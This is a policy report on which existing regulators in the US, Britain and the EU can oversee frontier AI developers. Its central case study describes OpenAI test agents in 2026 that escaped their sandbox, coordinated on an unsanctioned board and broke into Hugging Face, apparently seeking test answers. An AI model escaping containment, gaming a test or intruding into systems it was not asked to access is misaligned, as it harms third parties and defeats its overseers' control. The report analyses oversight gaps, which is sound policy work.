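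In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions cover what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Authorities therefore usually have to wait for somebody to cause harm. Almost all the public bodies that test models in these jurisdictions also lack the power to act on what they find.

### Three dangers and who could act on them

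Three powers matter most here: inspecting the developer, making it change a model, and stopping a release.

For biological weapons, the nearest regulators are the American health and agriculture departments, whose Federal Select Agent Program registers and inspects laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins. An AI developer normally holds none, so the program does not normally cover it. Federal law also makes it a crime to knowingly develop a biological weapon or help a foreign state or an organisation do so, but a company that sells a model to millions of people knows very little about what most of them intend. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) ranks the American powers that might apply to developers, and places both the program and the criminal law among the "somewhat less promising".

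Britain is in much the same position. The Health and Safety Executive supervises laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens but has no power over AI models. The AI Security Institute tests whether models could help people misuse such pathogens, but it cannot give orders to anyone.

Many more officials work on cyberattacks, but most deal with attackers or victims. Police can arrest a hacker, and bank supervisors can make a bank fix its software. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives only to civilian federal agencies.

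In June 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5. The Bureau had told the company only to suspend foreign nationals' access to that model and Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). An existing agency can therefore, in practice, take a model off the market. Two years earlier, Bullock had listed export rules among the most promising powers, along with the Defense Production Act. President Biden used that act in 2023 to require developers to report their safety tests, under an order that President Trump later withdrew.

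American export controls are an awkward tool for safety, though, because they govern who may receive American technology, but not how developers should test a model or what Americans may do with it. Britain could not copy the method, because its export controls cannot stop an American company from offering a model to British customers.

Agents that act against their instructions get the least oversight. An agent may cheat on a task, hide what it did, or break into a computer it was not asked to access. The Federal Trade Commission can act if a developer misled customers about its safeguards. A data protection authority can act if personal data is involved, as the UK's Information Commissioner's Office did in investigating xAI over Grok. Neither is responsible for checking a developer's tests before something goes wrong.

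| Danger | Who can inspect the developer? | Who can make it change the model? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | No regulator as a matter of routine | Nobody directly | In the US, possibly the Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Cyberattack | Bank supervisors, but only for a developer's work for banks | The Commerce Department, if it makes a change the price of lifting export controls | The Commerce Department, as in June 2026 |
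| Agents acting against instructions | Attorneys general, once they suspect that a company has broken the law | A court, if a lawsuit succeeds | A court, probably only after harm |

The EU is the exception, since its AI Office has all three powers over developers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack. It reduced the models' usual refusals to see the most they could do. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet.

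On 9 July the models found a way out, and two days later they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). They appear to have been looking for the answers to the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR found about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 had exchanged messages and files on a board OpenAI had not sanctioned. Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets.

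Cameron's *The five-day gap* describes how Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, announced it on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said the models were its own.

Companies did nearly all the early investigating. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check what the models had done on both companies' networks, and asked METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). METR's findings suggested the attack was much larger than people had thought, so investigators invited by a company can still produce unwelcome results. But OpenAI chose these investigators and agreed the terms with them.

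At the time, no public authority could check even simple facts. In its first account, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity. According to California's later complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. How OpenAI found out is probably the most important detail in the story for a regulator trying to judge the company's monitoring.

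California already had a law on the most capable models, SB 53. According to O'Melveny, it requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This requirement gave the state some warning that internal models could be dangerous, but the law did not give the Office a right to inspect OpenAI's test environment.

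SB 53 did not require a report on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office, told state legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that SB 53, like New York's law, counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that even when the state laws require a report, developers need to include very little in it.

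Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and EU rules, which found that neither requires developers to report near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Both measures would have been useful here, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents many times.

Criminal law was not much better suited to the case. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that the federal computer crime statute covers only intentional access, and argues that the defendant must be the one who intended it. The agents meant to get into Hugging Face, but apparently no person did. A prosecutor might get around this, perhaps by arguing that OpenAI had ignored earlier escapes. But a conviction would punish OpenAI for one attack without giving anyone the job of supervising its next test.

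Politicians reacted quickly. A bipartisan group of senators wrote on 3 August that the federal government "cannot be passive", according to Spencer Fane. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

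### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two laws that are not specific to AI. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised strict control over its tests, knew that its models could behave deceptively and destructively, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped.

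The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

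The lawsuit is the best evidence in this case for relying on existing authorities. Bonta did not need a new agency, an AI statute or authority over a particular sector to demand documents from a developer and ask a judge to make it change how it tests models. An attorney general can also act on all three model-level dangers, provided a developer has misled people or endangered the public. Other states can do something similar. MLex reports that panellists at a technology policy conference in Colorado said state attorneys general are already applying privacy and consumer protection law to AI incidents.

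A lawsuit is a slow and clumsy form of supervision, however. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants. If a court counted only 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The state may argue for counting violations differently, and it wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, but a binding order to change the company's practices would matter more. A judge would then have to decide what counts as safe containment without a technical standard to rely on.

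The attorney general also has trouble getting information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bank supervisors, by contrast, examine large banks all year, so they seldom have to go to court to find out what went wrong.

### Reaching developers through the banks they supply

Financial regulators have much closer access to the companies they supervise, and some of their powers extend to those companies' suppliers. If a developer sells to banks, those powers might reach its models.

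Britain's critical third parties regime, which Parliament created in 2023, goes furthest. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then make rules for that supplier, demand information from it, order an investigation and give it directions. Their rules require suppliers to report serious incidents, manage changes to their systems and test how they would cope with severe disruption. As a last resort, the regulators can stop a supplier from serving financial firms.

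For a developer, this could mean telling regulators before a risky update and proving that banks can keep working if the model fails. But the regime exists to keep financial services running, and a model that gives accurate advice on making a pathogen may never have an outage. Banning the developer from supplying banks would also leave the model available to everyone else.

Under the US Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank pays another company to do certain work, federal supervisors may examine that work as if the bank had done it on its own premises. Nobody has to designate the supplier first. Examiners could ask how a developer protects the bank's data or tests a new version before the bank's customers use it.

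The Act's wording dates from when banks outsourced their bookkeeping. It covers tasks such as sorting cheques, calculating interest and preparing statements, along with similar functions. Preparing a customer's transfer is probably similar enough, but a developer could dispute whether general conversation is. Either way, the supervisors' power covers the work done for the bank, not the model's other capabilities.

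Designation by FSOC is the least promising route because FSOC can designate only companies that are mainly financial, and AI developers are not. The rules that follow designation also cover matters such as capital and planning for failure, which would not make a developer's agents follow instructions, although more capital would help the developer survive a lawsuit.

| Route | What it could require of a developer | What it misses |
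|---|---|---|
| Critical third parties regime (Britain) | Incident reports, resilience tests and obedience to directions, after designation | Dangers that do not disrupt finance, and customers outside it |
| Bank Service Company Act (US) | Access for examiners to its work for banks | The model's other uses, and tests that serve no bank |
| FSOC designation (US) | Federal Reserve supervision and stricter financial rules | Any developer that is not mainly financial |

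None of these powers would have covered the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was not running it for a bank. They are better suited to the risk of many banks depending on one model. The British regime looks quite good for that, and a government could copy it for hospitals or power companies, but each regulator would still see only the part of the developer's work that affects its own sector.

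### Executive Order 14409

The US government has tried a more direct form of coordination. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave several existing agencies a share of the work on advanced models. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out who does what:

- The Treasury leads a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find software flaws and coordinate repairs.
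- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers.
- The director of the NSA, after consulting others, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- The Commerce Department's standards institute gives advice.
- The Justice Department prioritises cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

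A developer that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. But the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was among those who pushed for that language, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

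Just Security argues that Trump could not have created a licence without an existing statute to support it or a new one from Congress. A president can use an executive order to tell agencies to work together, but not to give them powers that Congress hasn't granted.

The order's classified test also covers only hacking, so it would not detect a model that is useless at hacking but very good at biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers may decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that the order provides no new money. The lack of money is more serious because CISA, according to the Brennan Center, has lost about a third of its staff under Trump.

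The agencies were due to finish the voluntary framework by 1 August, and a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration was still keeping it secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

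The government was already influencing releases. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers can hardly treat such requests as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) largely agrees, from the other side of politics.

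They have a good case. If they are right, the United States has something close to a licence, without the published standards, deadlines or right of appeal that a statute would normally provide. This may still be safer than having no check, but a developer cannot know what it must do to pass, and the public has no way to tell whether a model passed for good reasons.

The Hugging Face attack also shows that a review before release can miss risks from internal testing. On 9 July, the day after the report that GPT-5.6 had been cleared, agents running partly on GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from OpenAI's test environment. The government's reviewers may have done nothing wrong, because OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards for the test. The agents also ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI says was "never intended for public release". A pre-release review would not normally cover such a model.

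The order provides for a government test for dangerous ability, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a mandatory system would need one too. Congress could build on that test if it ever wants to require a licence for models that are very good at hacking.

### The biotechnology precedent

The White House faced a similar choice about genetically engineered organisms in the 1980s. Instead of asking for a new agency, its Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology in 1986. The framework divided products among three agencies under laws that mostly predated the technology:

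- The Department of Agriculture took plants that might be pests, and veterinary vaccines.
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took pesticides and various engineered microbes.
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took food, animal feed and medicines.

The principle was to regulate the product, whatever technique had produced it. Advocates of existing regulators now say much the same about AI.

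This worked fairly well for ordinary products. A company with an engineered maize plant that made its own insecticide could find out which agencies to approach. The Department of Agriculture considered whether the plant could become a pest, the EPA assessed the insecticide, and the FDA looked at the food. American farmers began planting engineered crops widely in 1996, and in 2016 the National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that foods from them were less safe than other foods.

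The problems arose when one agency's decision depended on others, or when a product did not fit an old law. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink maize for animal feed only, because it was unsure whether the maize could cause allergies in people. Farmers and grain dealers did not keep it separate from maize meant for food, and two years later it turned up in taco shells. Food companies had to recall hundreds of products, and the EPA then stopped approving crops for feed alone.

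In 2003 a company began selling aquarium fish with an added gene that made them glow. The FDA could have reviewed the fish under its powers over animal drugs but saw no reason to, since people do not eat them. In 2011 the Department of Agriculture decided it had no authority over a new herbicide-resistant grass, because its rules applied to plants engineered with material from plant pests and the grass's developer had used none.

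Fixing the gaps in U.S. biotechnology regulation took decades. In 2017 the White House published a clearer account of each agency's role, and the FDA transferred responsibility for engineered mosquitoes meant to reduce mosquito populations to the EPA. In 2020 the Department of Agriculture adopted rules based more on a plant's new traits than on how a company had made it. A federal court struck those rules down in December 2024.

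AI is harder to oversee through existing regulators than biotechnology was. The three agencies could regulate the companies that made the products, and could refuse to approve pesticides and medicines for sale. Most sector regulators have no such power over an AI developer. A developer also may not know what customers will do with its model, whereas a bag of seed has a fairly clear purpose.

The difference is even greater before a product exists. Since 1976 the National Institutes of Health had set containment rules for laboratories that worked with engineered organisms. The rules bound institutions that took its research money, and many private companies followed them voluntarily. So rules to prevent escapes from the laboratory already existed when the 1986 framework divided the products among regulators. OpenAI's test environment had no equivalent public rules.

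The government could adopt this part of the biotechnology system without a new agency. Bullock lists conditions on federal funding among the most promising existing powers, and several leading developers sell to the government. Contracts could require them to meet containment standards in all their tests and to admit inspectors. A developer could avoid these requirements by giving up the contracts, so this would work best on companies that badly want the government as a customer.

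### What would settle the question

The records of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control would be the most useful evidence. An independent reviewer could check in confidence whether any authority had the right to know about each one at the time and the power to order a fix. If one usually did, the problem is that authorities did not use their powers; otherwise, better coordination would not have helped.

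California's case will show how well an attorney general can use general law to supervise a developer. The most important questions are whether a court orders specific changes to OpenAI's tests and whether somebody qualified checks that the company makes them. A settlement mainly for money would be weak evidence that such supervision can work.

Without revealing secrets, the White House could publish how many models developers submitted under its voluntary framework, how many had serious faults, and how many of those faults the developers fixed before release. It should also say whether anyone submitted a model meant only for internal use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that the public should not have to simply trust institutions' assurances that AI is safe.

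Biological weapons are different because nobody should wait for an incident. Governments can ask their lawyers now what would happen if the AI Security Institute or its American counterpart found that an unreleased model gave serious help with a pathogen, and the developer wanted to release the model anyway. The lawyers should name the official who could stop the release and the law that official would use, and say how long it would take. If they cannot identify such an official, the legislature needs to give somebody that power.

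## Whether regulators have the skill and independence

An official with the legal power to stop a model's release also needs staff who can tell whether the model is dangerous, and enough job security to act on their advice. Existing regulators are often short of both, and a new agency might be too.

### How few people can test a model

It is hard to say how many AI specialists regulators employ, because each decides for itself who counts as one. In 2024 Ofcom said it had about 60 AI experts, probably far more than most British regulators. That year the government offered Britain's regulators £10 million between them to improve their AI skills, and the House of Commons science committee called the sum clearly insufficient. These figures are now old, and in February 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority said it planned to cut its staff by about a tenth.

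More of the money has gone to government institutes that test models but do not regulate. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and, according to the science department, DSIT, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

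The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. The Commerce Department recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A letter from U.S. House members (2026) gives the same figure, out of $55 million that Congress set aside for AI research and measurement at the centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and considers that far too little.

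| | AI Security Institute (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million, going by ABC News's comparison | $10 million to $15 million, depending on the source |
| Planned increase | An additional £120 million | To $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, if Congress agrees |
| Leadership | Interim director in June 2026 | Acting director in November 2026 |
| Power over developers | None | None |

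NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) describes the purpose of the planned American increase as promoting innovation and American "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". That purpose fits poorly with the job of telling American companies when their models are dangerous. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced his bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding.

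Low pay makes it hard for governments to hire AI experts. Most American civil servants cannot earn more than about $197,000 a year, roughly a fifth of what Thomas estimates a good AI engineer costs. The AI Security Institute advertised senior technical jobs in 2025 at up to about £145,000. Some people accept the lower pay, and the institute's leaders include former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But a regulator that offers less money and less interesting work than the institute will find it harder to recruit such people.

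A new agency would face the same pay problem unless Congress let it pay more than the ordinary civil service scale, as it lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the main bank supervisors do. Congress could just as easily allow higher pay for AI specialists at existing agencies. Without an exemption from the scale, a new agency would compete with other employers for the same few people, and might take many of them from the testing institutes.

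### Spreading experts out or pooling them

Corrigan and Daniels propose teaching sector specialists about AI. But one concern is that scarce AI experts achieve little when governments spread them across many agencies.

Britain has about 90 regulators. If the government divided the AI Security Institute's technical staff equally among them, each would get one person, or perhaps two. One person could not test whether a model helps with biological weapons, for example. That takes a biologist, an engineer who can build the test, and somebody who is good at getting around safeguards. It also takes computing power, secure premises and a developer willing to provide the model. Each regulator would have to pay for its own staff, computing power and premises.

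A bank examiner only needs to know which test results to ask for, whether they apply to the version the bank uses, and when an answer is evasive. A course could teach an experienced examiner these things fairly quickly, whereas an AI engineer would need years to learn how banks hide problems. So Corrigan and Daniels are right about checking how companies use a model, but the case for keeping experts together is stronger for testing the model itself.

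Regulators could therefore share a pool of testers while keeping their own examiners. Britain does something like this for cyber security. Under regulations from 2018, separate authorities supervise the security of energy, water, transport and digital services. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives them technical advice and publishes a common framework for assessing companies, but does not regulate anyone itself. The arrangement spares each authority from building its own team of security researchers, though it mostly covers the companies that run essential services, not the makers of the software they use.

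The EU's AI Act lets national authorities call on a shared scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, though they may have to pay for the help. The panel is still new, so it is too early to say how well this works when several countries want the same expert.

A shared pool without a legal basis can also disappear quickly. The US government had such a pool of software staff, a team called 18F that built and repaired digital services for any federal agency that asked. The Trump administration closed it in March 2025. If regulators rely on shared testers instead of hiring their own, they could all lose that expertise at once.

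A pool of AI testers would have two more problems. The first is deciding whose work comes first when a health regulator and a bank supervisor both need urgent tests, though an agreed rule, such as putting threats to life first, would mostly solve this. The harder problem is that developers give the AI Security Institute access voluntarily, and they might stop if its results could lead to fines. A legal right to test models would avoid this problem, whether a new agency or the pool held it.

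### What the Supreme Court decided in Trump v. Slaughter

Skilled staff can identify a dangerous model, but the head of their agency has to be willing to act. Congress had protected the heads of many agencies from dismissal over policy, but the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed most of that protection.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five seats with seven-year terms. The law allowed the president to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their continued service did not fit the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed such limits on dismissal.

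The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that other officials use it only as the president's deputies. The president can be responsible for what they do only if the president can dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The Court considers all of these executive power, so the president must be able to dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will.

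The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court let Fed governor Lisa Cook stay in office while she challenges her dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the case the only exception so far and explains that the Court relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which presidents did not control.

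It would be strange and legally risky for Congress to shelter AI oversight from politics by giving it to the Federal Reserve. The Court protected the Federal Reserve's governors to keep politicians from interfering with monetary policy, and AI testing has no obvious equivalent from the 1790s. Jones Day (2026) also notes that it remains unclear how much executive power the Federal Reserve can use while its governors keep that protection.

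The ruling itself covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* expects that companies may see policy change more often as presidents appoint people who share their priorities. A safety rule for AI developers that took two years to write might last only until the next election.

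A new agency would be as exposed to political pressure as a council of existing agencies such as the FTC and the SEC. Gadinis quotes a September post in which Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present, or a large majority to agree, before a commission can act. A large majority would normally have to include somebody from the minority party, but after *Slaughter* a president can dismiss the minority members, as Trump did at the FTC. A minimum attendance rule would discourage such dismissals, because the commission could not act until the Senate confirmed replacements.

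How well a stalled AI commission protects the public depends on whether developers need its approval to release a model. If they do, a commission with too few members to meet blocks every release, which gives the president a strong reason to fill the empty seats. But if developers can release models unless the commission objects, a president who wants less oversight can leave the seats empty.

Congress could also try to protect the testers, rather than the regulators, from dismissal. The Court left open the possibility that members of an agency with no executive power could keep this protection. A body that tested models with developers' consent and published the results might qualify, while officials whom the president can dismiss would decide how to respond. This arrangement is untested, and the protection might not survive if Congress also gave the testers power to demand models from developers.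 But it would let the public see a warning even if the officials ignored it.

State officials are another source of independence, because the ruling concerns the president's power over federal officials. Trump cannot dismiss California's attorney general for suing OpenAI, for example. Congress would remove this advantage of having several regulators if it stopped states from regulating AI development, as the White House wants.

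### How far FSOC depends on its chair

The president has always been able to remove the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), at will. After *Slaughter*, the same is probably true of nine of FSOC's ten voting members, all except the chair of the Federal Reserve. In *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump*, Gargano (2026) names the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration, which both have seats on FSOC, as agencies the ruling directly affects.

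The chair also has practical control over what FSOC discusses. The council's secretariat is part of the Treasury, and in December 2025 a Treasury official presented both the council's priorities for the year and a new approach to designating companies. FSOC's minutes show that the members covered both in a closed session of about 18 minutes, then opened the meeting to the public. They had seen material beforehand, and their deputies had discussed the designation proposal, but a member would still find it hard to change much in that time.

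Several members were also poorly placed to act independently. Three of the nine voting seats filled that day belonged to acting officials. Two were acting chairmen, and the third was Russell Vought, the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and also the White House budget director, whose deputy filled in for him. Acting officials can do the job well, but the Senate has not confirmed them in it and the president can replace them easily.

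FSOC's statute lets a majority of members call a meeting without the chair, which is a useful check. An AI council could go further by letting any two members put an item on the agenda and requiring the chair to publish a reply. Its staff could also work for the council as a whole. These rules would make it harder for one department to keep a danger off the agenda, though they would not make members independent of the president. A new agency with several commissioners would need similar rules, because its chair would probably control the agenda and the staff too.

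### Political pressure in Britain and on the testing institutes

Most British regulators are legally more independent of ministers than American agencies now are of the president. Ministers can still influence them through appointments, budgets and public instructions.

In December 2024 the prime minister and other ministers wrote to regulators asking for ideas to increase economic growth. The following month the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down, and the chancellor made clear that she wanted somebody who shared the government's strategy. Ministers chose Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair. In March 2025 they promised to cut the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter, and in May they published a steer asking the CMA to prioritise growth and investment.

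Elected ministers are entitled to tell regulators that growth matters, and the steer did not bind the CMA. But regulators may avoid cases that would embarrass the government, particularly when it is trying to attract AI companies. The public record is mixed. Under its new chair, the CMA still designated Google's search business, and Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened their cases about Grok in 2026. However, outsiders cannot easily count the cases that regulators dropped.

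Being new would not protect a British agency from this pressure. Ministers would probably appoint its head, and they could cut its budget if it relied on the Treasury. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Ofcom are somewhat safer because they get most of their money from fees on the industries they regulate. Parliament could fund an AI agency the same way and make safety its main objective. Industry fees would carry their own risk if a few large developers paid most of them.

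The AI Security Institute is closer to ministers than any of these regulators is. It is part of a government department that also promotes the AI industry, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. The institute mentions its "direct lines to No. 10" in a job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. These ties help it get a warning to the right people, but they also make it easier for ministers to ask for a softer one.

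The government also depends on the developers. It plans an AI Biosecurity Lab, supported by up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. The lab would detect biological threats, not judge those companies, so this is not a direct conflict of interest. Still, a minister might hesitate to punish a developer that is contributing to a flagship project.

In the United States, ABC News reports, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will weaken or suppress CAISI's findings. Others think closer contact could bring it more influence and money. In April its new director lost the job within days, and by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on models.

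The British institute published the weakness it found in GPT-5.5, while the American centre stopped publishing. This contrast suggests that closeness to political leaders does not by itself stop a testing body from publishing. A legal duty to publish within a set time, with security details removed, would protect both bodies better than a promise of independence.

### Who answers when a forum does nothing

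Each member of Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum answers to Parliament only for itself, as the Lords committee complained in 2021. The Financial Conduct Authority usually answers to the Treasury Committee, the Competition and Markets Authority to the Business and Trade Committee, and the Information Commissioner's Office to the science committee. If the forum's members agreed that a model had a dangerous fault but did nothing, members of Parliament might not hear all their explanations at one hearing.

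The courts would help even less. The DRCF makes no binding decisions, so a judge would have little to review. A person harmed by the fault would have to show that a particular regulator had broken one of its own duties, and British judges give regulators wide discretion over which cases to pursue.

In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that having several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Hamilton was writing about the presidency, but his warning also applies to a forum. The Court's remedy is to make the president answerable for everything the executive branch does. Voters then know whom to blame, but they judge a president on wars, prices and much else, and are unlikely to change their vote because an agency ignored a test result.

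A council with legal powers can do better if its statute requires it to act or explain why it hasn't. FSOC's members must sign an annual statement, but they don't have to designate any company. MetLife could sue FSOC for designating it, but a member of the public would struggle to sue FSOC for designating nobody. Most agencies face the same imbalance, which gives their heads a reason to be cautious.

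A new agency would make it easier to know whom to blame for a missed danger in a model, which is probably its clearest advantage here. It would not remove the imbalance in the courts unless the legislature also set deadlines for decisions. If a hospital's use of the model caused harm, the agency and the health regulator could still blame each other.

Parliament could get much of the same benefit by requiring the DRCF to name one regulator for every serious AI danger it discusses. That regulator would have to act, pass the matter to a body that can, or tell Parliament in writing that nobody has the power to act.

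### How to find out

A test could compare how well financial examiners and AI testers find faults separately and together. An engineer could build a copy of a bank's AI assistant with ten hidden faults, some in the model and some in how the bank uses it. FCA examiners, the AI Security Institute's testers, and a mixed team of both would each have a week to find them. If most of the faults the examiners missed were in the model, regulators should share testers. If the mixed team found far more faults than the other two combined, the testers should also spend time working inside the regulators.

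Regulators could publish how many of their staff can run such tests, how long AI vacancies stay open, and how many specialists leave for developers. If a pay rise filled the vacancies, there would be less need for a new agency. If it only moved people from one regulator to another, the money would be better spent on a shared pool of specialists.

To check independence, auditors could compare the testing institutes' draft reports with the published versions and ask who requested each change. In the United States, they could also record whether officials who act against a developer keep their jobs. Several dismissals soon after such actions would be strong evidence that regulators lack independence, though a single one might have other causes.

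A parliamentary committee could choose one AI danger that the DRCF has discussed but not dealt with, and ask all four regulators on the same day who is responsible for it. If they all name the same regulator, the forum has at least made responsibility clear. If each names one of the others, Parliament will have to decide.
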